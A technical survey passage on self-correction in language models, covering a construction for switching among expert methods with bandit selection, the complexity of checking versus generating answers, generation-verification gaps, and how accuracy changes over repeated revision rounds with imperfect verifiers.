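Suppose the sink has an attention score of 20 in every head. When an expert is active, the tokens its heads should read have scores of about 40, so softmax gives the sink almost no weight and the expert computes as usual. When the expert is inactive, those tokens have scores of about 0. With 1,000 other tokens in the text, the sink then receives more than 99.999% of the weight, so the expert contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

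The heads also have to detect which expert is active. If every expert has its own vocabulary, the tokens identify it. Experts that write in the same language share a vocabulary, so the text must contain markers showing where each expert's part begins. In the correction loop, the token that names the expert is the marker.

The same selection also hides earlier attempts. Each expert can answer a question, but the theorem doesn't require it to interpret another expert's failed answers. Its heads therefore attend only to the question and the response it is currently generating, so it behaves the same in the fifth round as it would have in the first. The bandit network takes only the names and scores as input.

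The construction picks out the right stretch of text using position vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a query aimed at one position scores close to zero at all the others. In m dimensions, only m directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so about log N extra entries are enough for N positions.

This loop cannot repair an answer, because the experts never see earlier responses. If an expert sets up a problem correctly but makes a carrying error, no later round corrects it. At best, the same expert starts again and avoids the mistake by chance. Each round passes on only a short record of scores, for instance that expert 6 scored −0.30 and expert 2 scored −0.02, so deleting the old responses would not change anything that follows. The theorem is about choosing among methods, which is much narrower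 than what people usually mean by self-correction.

### How far the last answer can fall short

The guarantee concerns *simple regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and the expected reward of the latest attempt. Bandit theorists often study the sum of this gap over all rounds instead, but simple regret suits a user who reads only the final answer.

The theorem has two conditions. One expert must have an expected reward within λ of the best possible reward for the question. The bandit network's choice in round T must have an expected reward within reg(T) of the best expert's, where reg(T) shrinks towards zero as T grows. If q is the question, u any possible response, u_T the response in round T and r the reward, then

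max r(q, u) − E[r(q, u_T)] ≤ λ + reg(T)

where the maximum is over all responses u, and E denotes the average over the network's random choices. The inequality follows by adding the two gaps. If a perfect response scores 1, the best expert averages 0.95, and the bandit network's choice in round T averages 0.03 less than that, then the last response averages at least 0.92. The hard part of the proof is the merged network, which must reproduce the behaviour of nine separate ones.

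How quickly reg(T) shrinks depends on how much the scores vary. If each expert's score on a given question never changes, the bandit network can try all K experts once and then stay with the best, so its regret is zero from round K + 1 onwards. If an expert's scores vary, one trial is a poor guide to its average. A simple strategy is to use all the experts equally often and then choose the one with the best average. For scores between 0 and 1, its regret is at most about √(K log K / T), up to a constant factor, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

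An algorithm called UCB wastes fewer rounds on bad experts. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / m) to the average score of an expert that it has used m times in t rounds, and picks the expert with the highest total. Suppose that after 52 rounds one expert averages 0.6 over 50 trials and another averages 0.5 over two. Their totals are about 1.0 and 2.5, so UCB picks the second expert, which has had too few trials to dismiss. However, UCB keeps returning to weaker experts at ever longer intervals, and it could do so in the last round. A network with low simple regret must avoid exploring in that round.

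Baihe Huang and colleagues assume that the bandit network exists rather than constructing it. In terms of computing power, this is a mild assumption. Averaging scores, adding a bonus and finding the largest total are all within TC0, so by the results on blank tokens some fixed-depth Transformer can approximate them. But those results are for Transformers with feed-forward layers, and the networks in this theorem have only attention layers. Someone would still have to show that attention layers alone can do the calculation.

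*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* gives some related support by proving that a negligible change to any next-token predictor can ensure that decisions based on its predictions have low regret, even against an opponent. The model must be able to use the whole history, since in general no such change exists for a model with a limited context window. The setting differs because a separate decision maker acts on the model's forecasts, but a bandit network similarly needs its whole record. If the surrounding program cut the oldest scores to save space, the network might go back to a method that had already failed.

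A user with an exact verifier can also do better than the theorem guarantees by using the scores to choose among an expert's responses, not just to choose the expert. Suppose the best expert is right 70% of the time, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Then λ is 0.3, and the theorem guarantees no more than a 70% chance that the last response is right, however many rounds the loop runs. But the verifier scores every response, so the user can keep the best-scoring one instead of the last. With three attempts by this expert, that gives a 97% chance of a right answer.

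### Eight methods, one of them right

In the simplest case, a model knows eight methods, one of which always solves the question while the other seven never do, and the verifier reports only whether a response is right. A model that reads its record never repeats a method that has failed, and it keeps using the right method once it finds it. If it tries the methods in random order, its t-th response is right with probability t/8. The eighth response is always right, because by then the model has either found the right method or has only that one left to try.

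By comparison, a model that ignores its earlier attempts and picks a method uniformly at random each time may pick the same failing method repeatedly, even with a perfect verifier to recognise success. The chance that at least one of t attempts is right is 1 − (7/8)ᵗ.

| Attempts | Elimination | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 41% |
| 8 | 100% | 66% |
| 16 | 100% | 88% |
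| 23 | 100% | 95% |

Elimination has a moderate advantage on average, needing 4.5 attempts where independent drawing needs eight. The advantage becomes large when the model strongly prefers the wrong methods. If it draws the right one only 1% of the time, independent drawing has an 8% chance of success within eight attempts and needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance. Elimination still finishes within eight, because each failure rules out a method, however strongly the model preferred it. A correction loop with reliable feedback is therefore most useful where a model's first choices are consistently bad.

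A short program could do the same without a bandit network by requesting each of the eight methods by name, running them all at the same time, and keeping the response with the best score. With the theorem's construction, though, the user doesn't need to know which methods the model has. According to the abstract of *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, one architecture can solve several tasks "without prior knowledge of the specific task" behind a query. The construction uses a single set of weights for several problems, while earlier expressiveness theorems mostly provide one network per problem.

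### How much of the work the verifier does

The theorem places few restrictions on the experts, so it covers some cases in which the model contributes nothing. One is the loop that answers a yes-or-no question and reverses its answer when told it was wrong. This loop needs only two experts, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". Similarly, eight experts, each with a different fixed answer, can solve any problem that has only those eight possible answers.

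The theorem is more informative when the possible answers far outnumber the experts. Eight networks that each output one fixed proof cannot cover all page-long proofs. At least one network must be able to write the proof that the question requires, and the verifier only helps choose among the eight, which provides three bits of information. In such cases, the merged network can solve only problems that at least one of its experts could solve alone, but it can identify which expert that is.

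The merged network has to be wide. With eight experts and a bandit network whose vectors have 1,000 entries each, it needs vectors of at least 9,000 entries, and with a thousand experts it would need about a million. Every forward pass also runs all the experts, although the sinks cancel the work of all but one. Baihe Huang and colleagues prove that this width is enough, but they don't estimate the smallest width that would do. Real methods have much in common (nearly all of them use arithmetic, for instance), and a trained model can presumably store the shared parts once, so the construction probably overstates the width needed for many methods.

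Exact scores are a stronger requirement. A test suite or a proof checker may come close to providing them, but a model that judges its own work usually does not. Noisy or biased scores can lead the bandit network to settle on the wrong expert.

### Copying or reversing a string

Baihe Huang and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with an artificial task. Each prompt contains a 3-SAT formula with four variables and 20 clauses, followed by a string of five letters, each an a or a b. If some choice of values for the variables makes the formula true, the network must copy the string. Otherwise, it must write it backwards. The difficulty is in telling which method applies, since copying and reversing are both easy.

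In the training data, nine formulas out of ten were satisfiable, while in the test data only half were. A network that learned to copy nearly every string would do well in training and badly in the test, which gives feedback something to correct. Accuracy with and without the verifier's feedback was as follows:

| Network | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-nano | 1.23% | 2.56% | 1.33 |
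| GPT-micro | 63.19% | 93.09% | 29.90 |
| GPT-mini | 63.19% | 98.57% | 35.38 |
| Gopher-44M | 63.19% | 99.15% | 35.96 |

Without feedback, the three larger networks all score 63.19%, apparently because they learned to ignore the formula and copy the string. Satisfiable formulas make up half of the test, and a network that always copies is right on all of them. It is also right on the other half whenever the string reads the same in both directions, as 8 of the 32 possible strings do. Its expected score is therefore 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%, close to the networks' score. The networks' result is poor, because the formulas are so small that a program could settle each one by checking all 16 combinations of values.

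Language models have a similar bias. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* that models predict "satisfiable" too often, so conventional accuracy figures can make them look better at such problems than they are.

Feedback raised the scores of these three networks to between 93% and 99%, but the improvement did not require better analysis of the formula. Only two answers are possible, so a verdict of "wrong" reveals the right one. A program that copies the string first, and reverses it if the verifier rejects the copy, would score 100% without using the formula. The experiment shows that trained networks can learn to switch methods after a bad score, but not that feedback helped them solve 3-SAT.

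Baihe Huang and colleagues take the differences between the networks as evidence that self-correction needs additional capacity, as their construction does. GPT-nano is weak evidence for this because its 1.23% is below the 3.1% it would get by guessing among the 32 strings. It had not learned to copy, and a network that can carry out neither method gains nothing by switching between them. The other three are a better comparison because they start from the same score. If feedback made none of their right answers wrong, GPT-micro corrected 81% of its wrong ones, GPT-mini 96% and Gopher-44M 98%. The larger networks were better at switching, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of width, which the theorem is about, from the effect of overall size.

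A task with more methods would test the theorem more directly. If the formula selected one of eight ways to rearrange the string, a single "wrong" would rule out only one of them, so the network would have to use its whole record of earlier attempts and scores. Over eight attempts, a network that tracked which methods had failed would approach 100% success, while one that picked a method at random each time would succeed about 66% of the time.

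An online summary of the conference version of *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* describes a further test with real language models. Three small models answered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, served as the verifier.

| Model | Voting, 64 samples | Best of 4 samples | Self-correction, 4 attempts | Gain over best of 4, in points |
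|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.33% | 59.68% | 79.29% | 19.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.33% | 80.58% | 81.19% | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.67% | 4.84% | 24.52% | 19.68 |

Four verified samples did slightly better than 64 votes with every model, as the two sampling theorems predict. But the two competitions have only 60 problems between them, and each difference is only one or two problems, so the results are weak evidence on whether the number of samples needed grows with 1/D or 1/D².

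The gains from self-correction are much larger for two of the models, and elimination cannot account for them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ruling out three of them hardly narrows the search. The two models may have switched to a better method after a bad verdict, as in the theorem. They may also have learned from hints about the mathematics in the feedback of the verifier, which has many times more weights than they do. The second explanation fits the result for Qwen3-4B, which gained less than one point over best-of-4. It was the strongest of the three models and so had the least to learn from a larger one. Repeating the test with a verifier that returns only a number could help distinguish the two explanations.

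## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one

The theorems about scores assume that a verifier is available. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has to verify its own answer and recognise errors it has just made. People who expect this to work usually argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with a finished Sudoku. Complexity theory supports this argument for some problems and contradicts it for others.

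### Checking a path and finding one

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a chain of reasoning as a path through a directed graph. Each node is an intermediate conclusion and each edge is a valid step of inference, so reasoning from a premise s to a conclusion t means finding a path from s to t.

Suppose the lines are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F, and someone proposes the path A, C, E, F. A checker only has to look up A→C, C→E and E→F in the list. The lookups don't depend on each other, so a network can do them all at once, however long the path is, and then test whether they all succeeded. Checking is therefore in TC0, and some Transformer of fixed depth can do it in a single forward pass.

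To find the path, the network must also discover that B leads to a dead end, which it cannot tell from A alone. Deciding whether any path leads from s to t is *NL-complete*. NL is the class of problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. Here, the machine remembers only its current point and guesses the next one. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NL. A fixed-depth network therefore cannot find paths in every graph in a single pass unless TC0 equals NL.

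Some conclusions need several premises at once. For example, a road is icy if it has rained *and* frozen. Feng and colleagues show that finding a derivation in a graph of such rules, called an *and-or graph*, is P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in P, so a single pass cannot do it unless TC0 equals P. Their proof about checking covers only simple paths, but the same idea works here if the derivation lists its conclusions in order, because the checker can test in parallel whether each conclusion's premises appear earlier in the list.

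NL lies inside TC1, the class for majority circuits of logarithmic depth, so a TC1 circuit can find a path in an ordinary graph. The circuit starts from a table of which points are joined, combines the table with itself to get all connections of up to two steps, then four, then eight, and covers the whole graph after about log n doublings. Their claim that this problem is beyond TC1 unless NL equals TC1 is therefore wrong, though their claim about TC0 still stands.

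This gap between checking and finding applies to models that write nothing before they answer. With a polynomial chain of thought, a model can solve every problem in P, so it can also find the path, for example by listing each point it reaches until t appears. Checking and finding then differ only in how much computation they take, though the difference may be large. In a graph with a million lines, a search may have to examine most of them, while checking a path of ten points takes nine lookups. A model that writes only the path, like the networks that Mirtaheri and colleagues trained on shortest paths, doesn't have the benefit of writing out its search first.

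For NP-complete problems, checking an answer is probably easier than producing one, even with chain of thought. A network can check a three-colouring of a map by comparing the colours on both sides of every border at the same time. But if P differs from NP, no model with a polynomial-length chain of thought can find a colouring for every map that has one. An intrinsic self-correction loop with polynomially many rounds has the same limit, because it amounts to one polynomial-length chain of thought. It would fail on some colourable maps even if it judged every attempt correctly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, describe generation as "provably harder" than checking for many problems of this kind, but nobody has proved this.

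### Answers without working

A path is easy to check because it shows every step. If a model answers only "yes, there is a path", the checker has no steps to check and must solve the problem again. The same is true of any yes-or-no answer.

The same is true of the five cups. Suppose a model proposes the final order ECADB after a long list of swaps and shows no working. If a fixed-depth network could check any proposed order, a larger network of fixed depth could check all 120 orders in parallel and output the one that passed. Checking a bare answer is therefore as hard as finding it, and a model can't do either in a single pass unless TC0 equals NC1. But if the model writes the order after every swap, each line should follow from the one before by one known swap, and a network can check all the lines at once. So a model has a much better chance of finding its mistake in one pass if its first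 attempt includes the working.

### Confirming the shortest tour

Even a complete answer can be hard to check. Suppose the task is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. A checker can easily confirm that a proposed route visits every city and is under 1,000 kilometres long, but confirming that no other route is shorter is much harder. Nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would always prove a shortest route is the shortest, and most theorists believe that none exists.

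In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) use this example to argue for a general limit on language models. A model needs about N²d operations to process N tokens with vectors of d entries, whatever the text asks for. On their system, a model with three billion weights used 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token input, whether the input was a question about renewable energy or an equation. Some tasks provably need more than N²d operations. They conclude that a model must fail at such tasks, and that a second model cannot reliably verify the first one's answers.

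This argument applies only to a single forward pass, which takes N²d operations and produces one token. A model that writes T tokens makes T passes. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey results showing that polynomially many tokens are enough to solve every problem in P, including those that take n³ steps or more.

Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply and give two reasons to doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. The first is that each step of such a model can still do only the same bounded amount of computation. But many bounded steps can add up to a long computation, as they do in any computer. The second, that real token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks, is stronger. A task that needs exponentially many steps will exceed any practical budget. However, this limits every checker that has to do the same computation, whether it is a model or an ordinary program.

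Some of their examples also make tasks look harder than they are. Counting the k-word sentences that a vocabulary of n words allows only requires multiplying k copies of n together, but they say a model cannot do it because there are nᵏ such sentences. For the shortest tour of 20 cities, they count about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which is how many a checker would have to compare if it used no bounds or shortcuts. A 1962 method that stores the best way through each subset of the cities needs only about 400 million steps. Its running time still grows exponentially with the number of cities, so confirming the shortest tour remains a good example of a check that can be as hard as the original problem.

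### What an outside verdict adds

These results also imply, though the papers do not state this, that a model with a polynomial-length chain of thought could, with suitable weights, perform the same check as any external checker that runs in polynomial time and receives only the question and the attempt. Such a checker therefore doesn't expand the set of problems the model could solve in principle. It does save the model computation, and it may be more reliable, since a program makes fewer mistakes than a trained model. If a checker also uses information that isn't in the prompt, such as the result of a hidden test or a measurement, the model can't make up for the missing information with more computation.

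With the five cups, a model can find the final order by elimination if a judge says yes or no to each guess. But a model that writes down the order after each swap doesn't need the judge, because the list of swaps determines the answer. If someone makes a few more swaps that aren't on the list, the model can't work out the final order from the prompt, however much it writes. A judge who looks at the cups then supplies information the prompt lacks, and the model can find the right one of the 120 orders after at most 119 rejections.

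Elimination works on multiple-choice tests because they offer so few possible answers, but it would be hopeless for colouring a large map, which has too many possible colourings. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) avoided multiple-choice tests for this reason in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't help the model improve its next attempt. The loop stops at the first "right", so the model only ever sees "wrong" before it tries again. A model that always picks its highest-scoring token could therefore have listed all its attempts in advance, and the judge would only have selected one from the list. If the feedback also includes the first place in the row where the cup is wrong, the model needs at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 rejections instead of 119.

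Stechly and colleagues compared these kinds of feedback using GPT-4 and 100 problems per task. Blocksworld is a planning task in which the model must rearrange stacks of blocks, and the "Mystery" version disguises the same task with unrelated words. An exact checker is a program that checks answers without making mistakes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker, yes or no | Exact checker names first error | 15 fresh answers, exact checker |
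|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

In the last column, GPT-4 received the same question each time, with no record of its earlier attempts, and did about as well as with yes-or-no feedback in three of the four tasks. This fits the deduction that such feedback only selects among attempts. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, a result Stechly and colleagues overlook when they see very little difference between the kinds of feedback.

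In three of the tasks, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers than when it gave a single answer. In graph colouring, it only had to compare the colours at the two ends of each line in the graph, yet it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Stechly and colleagues argue that a problem's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a language model, since the model may be doing something closer to approximate retrieval than to computation. GPT-4 is now an old model, but later measurements bear on this claim.

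### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement that comes from letting a verifier filter a generator's answers:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g the verifier, and J the average score of the answers, which equals accuracy if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In intrinsic self-correction, f and g are the same model. The definition also covers verifiers that reweight answers instead of discarding them.

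Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times, and the verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, a gap of 24 points. The *relative gap* divides this by the largest possible rise, here 60 points, to give 40%, and then averages the results over all questions. On a single question, the gap is positive whenever the verifier accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

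Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had a model check each answer once. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. In one method, the model wrote out its reasons and scored the answer from 1 to 10. In another, they used the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct".

A positive gap doesn't show that checking is easier than producing. Suppose a model checks a sum by adding it up again and accepts the answer if the two results match. If the model is right 60% of the time and rarely makes the same mistake twice, matching results are almost certainly right, although the check took as much work as the original addition. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the "verifier" is a majority vote over several answers, which involves no checking.

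Feng and colleagues also measured a gap without asking a model to check answers. Their verifier picks the answer whose text it assigns the highest probability. Across three small models and three mathematics tests, the best verifier for a model's answers was usually one of the other models. They applied this finding in a training method where the models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as a reference. Accuracy rose on average by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the test, and the largest gaps shrank by 26% to 40% in total. To explain why the method works, they assume that the group judges answers better than any one model produces them, and they cite their theorems in support. But the theorems show only that a network with suitable weights could check well, not that these three models do.

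### Larger and newer models

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers to mathematics problems, even though they got some of the answers right. Among larger models, with some methods of checking, the relative gap grew steadily with the logarithm of training compute. When one model checked another's answers, a stronger verifier increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it, presumably because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

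In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that this trend does not continue in newer models. They tested 37 models on nine tasks and measured *verifier gain*, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, but gained more when a model from another family checked them.

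The two studies may not conflict, because Lu and colleagues also found clear gains from self-checking in older model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases are only a rough sign of real checking, but the explanation fits the theory, since a longer chain of thought can do anything a separate round of checking can.

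Lu and colleagues also found that a verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled the generator's. This would explain the advantage of using a verifier from a different model family. A check is useful only if it is unlikely to repeat the original mistake, and a model checking itself is more likely to repeat it than a model with different training.

Verifier gain can exaggerate how much a loop would improve results, because it pools answers to all the questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones, with equally many of each. A verifier accepts every answer to an easy question and a random tenth of the answers to hard ones, so within any question it is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. Yet 83% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 50% of all answers, which gives it a verifier gain of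 33 points. A loop that resampled until this verifier accepted would still be right only 50% of the time. Lu and colleagues ran such loops on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question, and the actual gains closely tracked the predicted ones. The measure therefore seems reliable for comparing pairs of models, though not necessarily for predicting the exact gain on a particular task.

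Extra computation may also improve checking. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to all possible scores, instead of only the score it writes. It also repeats the evaluation and splits it into separate criteria. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on coding, robotics and medical benchmarks without additional training.

### Puzzles, products and facts

Complexity predicts to some extent which tasks benefit from checking, which is evidence against Stechly and colleagues' argument that it is irrelevant to language models. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku and 3-SAT, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check, than on factual questions or matrix multiplication. Gains were also larger on school and competition mathematics.

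However, an easy check doesn't help a model that cannot carry it out. Song and colleagues tested the Qwen-2 models on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. The version with 72 billion weights solved 8.82% of them, and filtering its own answers added 16.99 points. The versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that models see many examples of checked mathematics in training but few of checked Sudoku.

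Matrix multiplication shows that a model may also need to know a fast way to check an answer. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut for verifying a matrix product in the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues say that there is none. His method tests whether A times B equals C by comparing A(Br) with Cr, where r is a random vector of zeros and ones. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss an error less than once in a million. Each test takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way. The small gains on this task suggest that the models did not use the shortcut.

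Song and colleagues found generation-verification gaps below one point on a set of factual questions, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. Small gaps seem plausible here, since a model either knows the capital of a country or doesn't. But Davidson and colleagues found that models often recognise facts they cannot recall. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for "Blue Striped Axzazari", and tested them throughout training. The models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could state it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the original fact sooner than the ability to recognise it.

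Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT 5.4. It was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If these rates also held for its own answers, discarding the ones it rejected would raise accuracy from 50% to 87% among those that remained. The rates probably don't hold, because a model's own mistakes are the ones it finds most plausible.

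Differences in method may explain why the two studies disagree about factual questions. Davidson and colleagues gave the model the right answer to judge, whereas Song and colleagues' models could select only from answers they had produced themselves. A model that would recognise the right answer but never produces it gains nothing from an intrinsic loop, though it would gain from one in which a search engine or a person suggests candidates.

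More reasoning effort hardly changed how accurately GPT 5.4 judged facts, because it made the model more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. Training on new information can also leave a model's judgement out of date. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed version of an invented fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct too.

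## How errors accumulate over repeated rounds

A model that reviews its own answers can leave a wrong answer as it is or replace a right answer with a wrong one. A correction loop repeats the review, so both the repairs and the damage add up. The rates at which a review corrects wrong answers and replaces right ones with wrong ones are enough for a first estimate of the final accuracy.

### Two rates and a limit

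Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that the round makes right, and the error-introduction rate e is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After the round, the right answers are those that survived plus those that the round repaired:

a′ = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)c

If a reviewer corrects 30% of wrong answers (c = 0.3) and spoils 10% of right ones (e = 0.1), one round of review raises an accuracy of 60% to 54% + 12% = 66%, but lowers an accuracy of 80% to 72% + 6% = 78%. Accuracy falls in the second case because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

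Accuracy stops changing when a round turns as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Then ae = (1 − a)c, which gives a = c/(c + e), or 75% in the example. Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − c − e, here 0.6. Starting from 60%, accuracy rises to 66%, 69.6% and 71.8% in the first three rounds, and is within about a point of the limit after five. If the rates stay the same, a better first draft doesn't change the limit.

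A round helps only if c/e is greater than a/(1 − a). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that c must be more than three times e at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times e at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a reviewer that spoils more than one in 19 right answers therefore lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and points out that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

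If c and e are constant and add up to less than one, accuracy moves towards the limit each round and never crosses it. Later rounds therefore change accuracy in the same direction as the first, but by less each time. Under these conditions, accuracy cannot rise and then fall.

### Predicting five rounds from one

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, measured the two rates in a single round, used this model to forecast accuracy over five rounds, and compared the forecast with the actual results. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight sets of questions, and prompted each revision by asking the question again. For Llama3-8B, accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. They describe the fit as close, but they judge it by comparing plotted curves and report no average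 error in the main text.

In each round of their experiment, the model sees only its latest answer, so they treat the two rates for a given question as constant. This is an approximation even for one question, because some wrong answers are easier to repair than others and the mix can change between rounds. The rates for a whole set of questions can change much more. For example, a model might start with 60 right answers out of 100 and never spoil a right one. Of the 40 wrong answers, 20 are slips, which it repairs 60% of the time, and 20 are errors it can never repair. The first round repairs 12 of the 40, a correction rate of 30%. The second repairs about 5 of the remaining 28, or 17%. The two-state model with the first round's rates predicts that accuracy will approach 100%, but the actual accuracy can't exceed 80%.

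Repair seems to depend heavily on the question. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repair their own programs and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. Reitich measured how such differences affect forecasts, using arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. Rates averaged over all levels predicted accuracy on a similar mixture to within 0.8 percentage points on average. When the test contained only one level, these averaged rates were off by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 points for rates measured separately at each level.

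The rates at which a model corrects wrong answers and ruins right ones also depend on the whole setup, not just on the model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading worked solutions by a weaker model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but got 114 wrong that it had previously got right, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers and ruined 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

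*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) uses the same two rates to decide whether to run a self-correction loop at all. Its main result is that, across seven models and three sets of questions, the models with an error-introduction rate below 0.5% kept or improved their accuracy, and the rest lost some. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, got worse.

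The two-state model puts the boundary at e = c(1 − a)/a, so the 0.5% figure is not a general rule. With a correction rate of 10%, the boundary is about 0.5% for a model that is right 95% of the time, but 6.7% for one that is right 60% of the time. Liu and Meng's causal test is more informative. A prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything cut its error-introduction rate from 2% to zero and turned a 6.2-point loss in accuracy into a 0.2-point gain. A 2% rate can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The small gain also shows that avoiding new errors does little by itself to improve accuracy.

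If the rates differ between questions, a program could decide question by question whether to revise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, trained small networks to predict the two rates from the question, along with the chance that the first answer is right. Their program keeps the first answer if that chance is above the predicted limit. They report better results than existing methods on five benchmarks, though their full procedure also uses a verifier's scores to decide when to stop.

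### What a faulty verifier lets through

Some loops stop as soon as a verifier accepts an answer, so later rounds cannot damage it. Their weakness is that the verifier may accept a wrong answer. Suppose 10% of independent attempts at a hard question are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, about 10 are right and 90 are wrong. The verifier accepts about 9 of each, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

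The loop needs five or six attempts on average before the verifier accepts one. Allowing a thousand attempts would not improve the result, because the accepted answer has a 50% chance of being right in whichever round it is accepted. Continuing the loop and checking the current answer in every round does not help either. Such a loop replaces a wrong answer with a right one when the verifier rejects the wrong answer and the next attempt is right, so c = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It replaces a right answer with a wrong one when the verifier rejects the right answer and the next attempt is wrong, so e = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability that the current answer is right therefore again approaches 50%.

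Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers to its rate for wrong ones, here nine. If 10% of attempts are right, odds of 1 to 9 become even, and half of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 1% are right, odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11, and about 92% of accepted answers are wrong. Accepted answers are therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where the loop also runs longest. A second check with the same acceptance rates and independent errors would multiply the odds by nine again, raising the share of accepted answers that are right from 50% to 90% in the first case. Repeating a check that always accepts the same wrong answers would not improve the odds.

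When a verifier returns a numerical score, errors in that score can also lead a loop to a worse answer. Suppose every possible answer's score is within s of its true reward, and a theorem like the one on switching between methods guarantees that the last answer scores on average at most g below the highest-scoring answer. The last answer's true reward is then on average at most g + 2s below that of the best answer, because the score may be s too low for the best answer and s too high for the last one.

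The loss of 2s can occur. With s = 0.05, an answer worth 0.90 and an answer worth 0.80 can both score 0.85, so the loop may return the worse one. More rounds may shrink g but not 2s. The condition is also demanding, because it covers every answer the loop might produce. If a verifier returns only 0 or 1 and accepts even one wrong answer, then s is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Checking every step

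A verifier can help more if it checks each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves when this helps and tests it on very small Transformers. In the basic method, the model proposes a step and then marks it right or wrong. If it marks the step wrong, the program discards the step and the model tries again from the same point. The model doesn't read its rejected steps, so it generates a new step instead of repairing the old one. Yu and colleagues left repair out because tiny models found it hard to learn and gained little from it.

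#### When step-by-step checking helps

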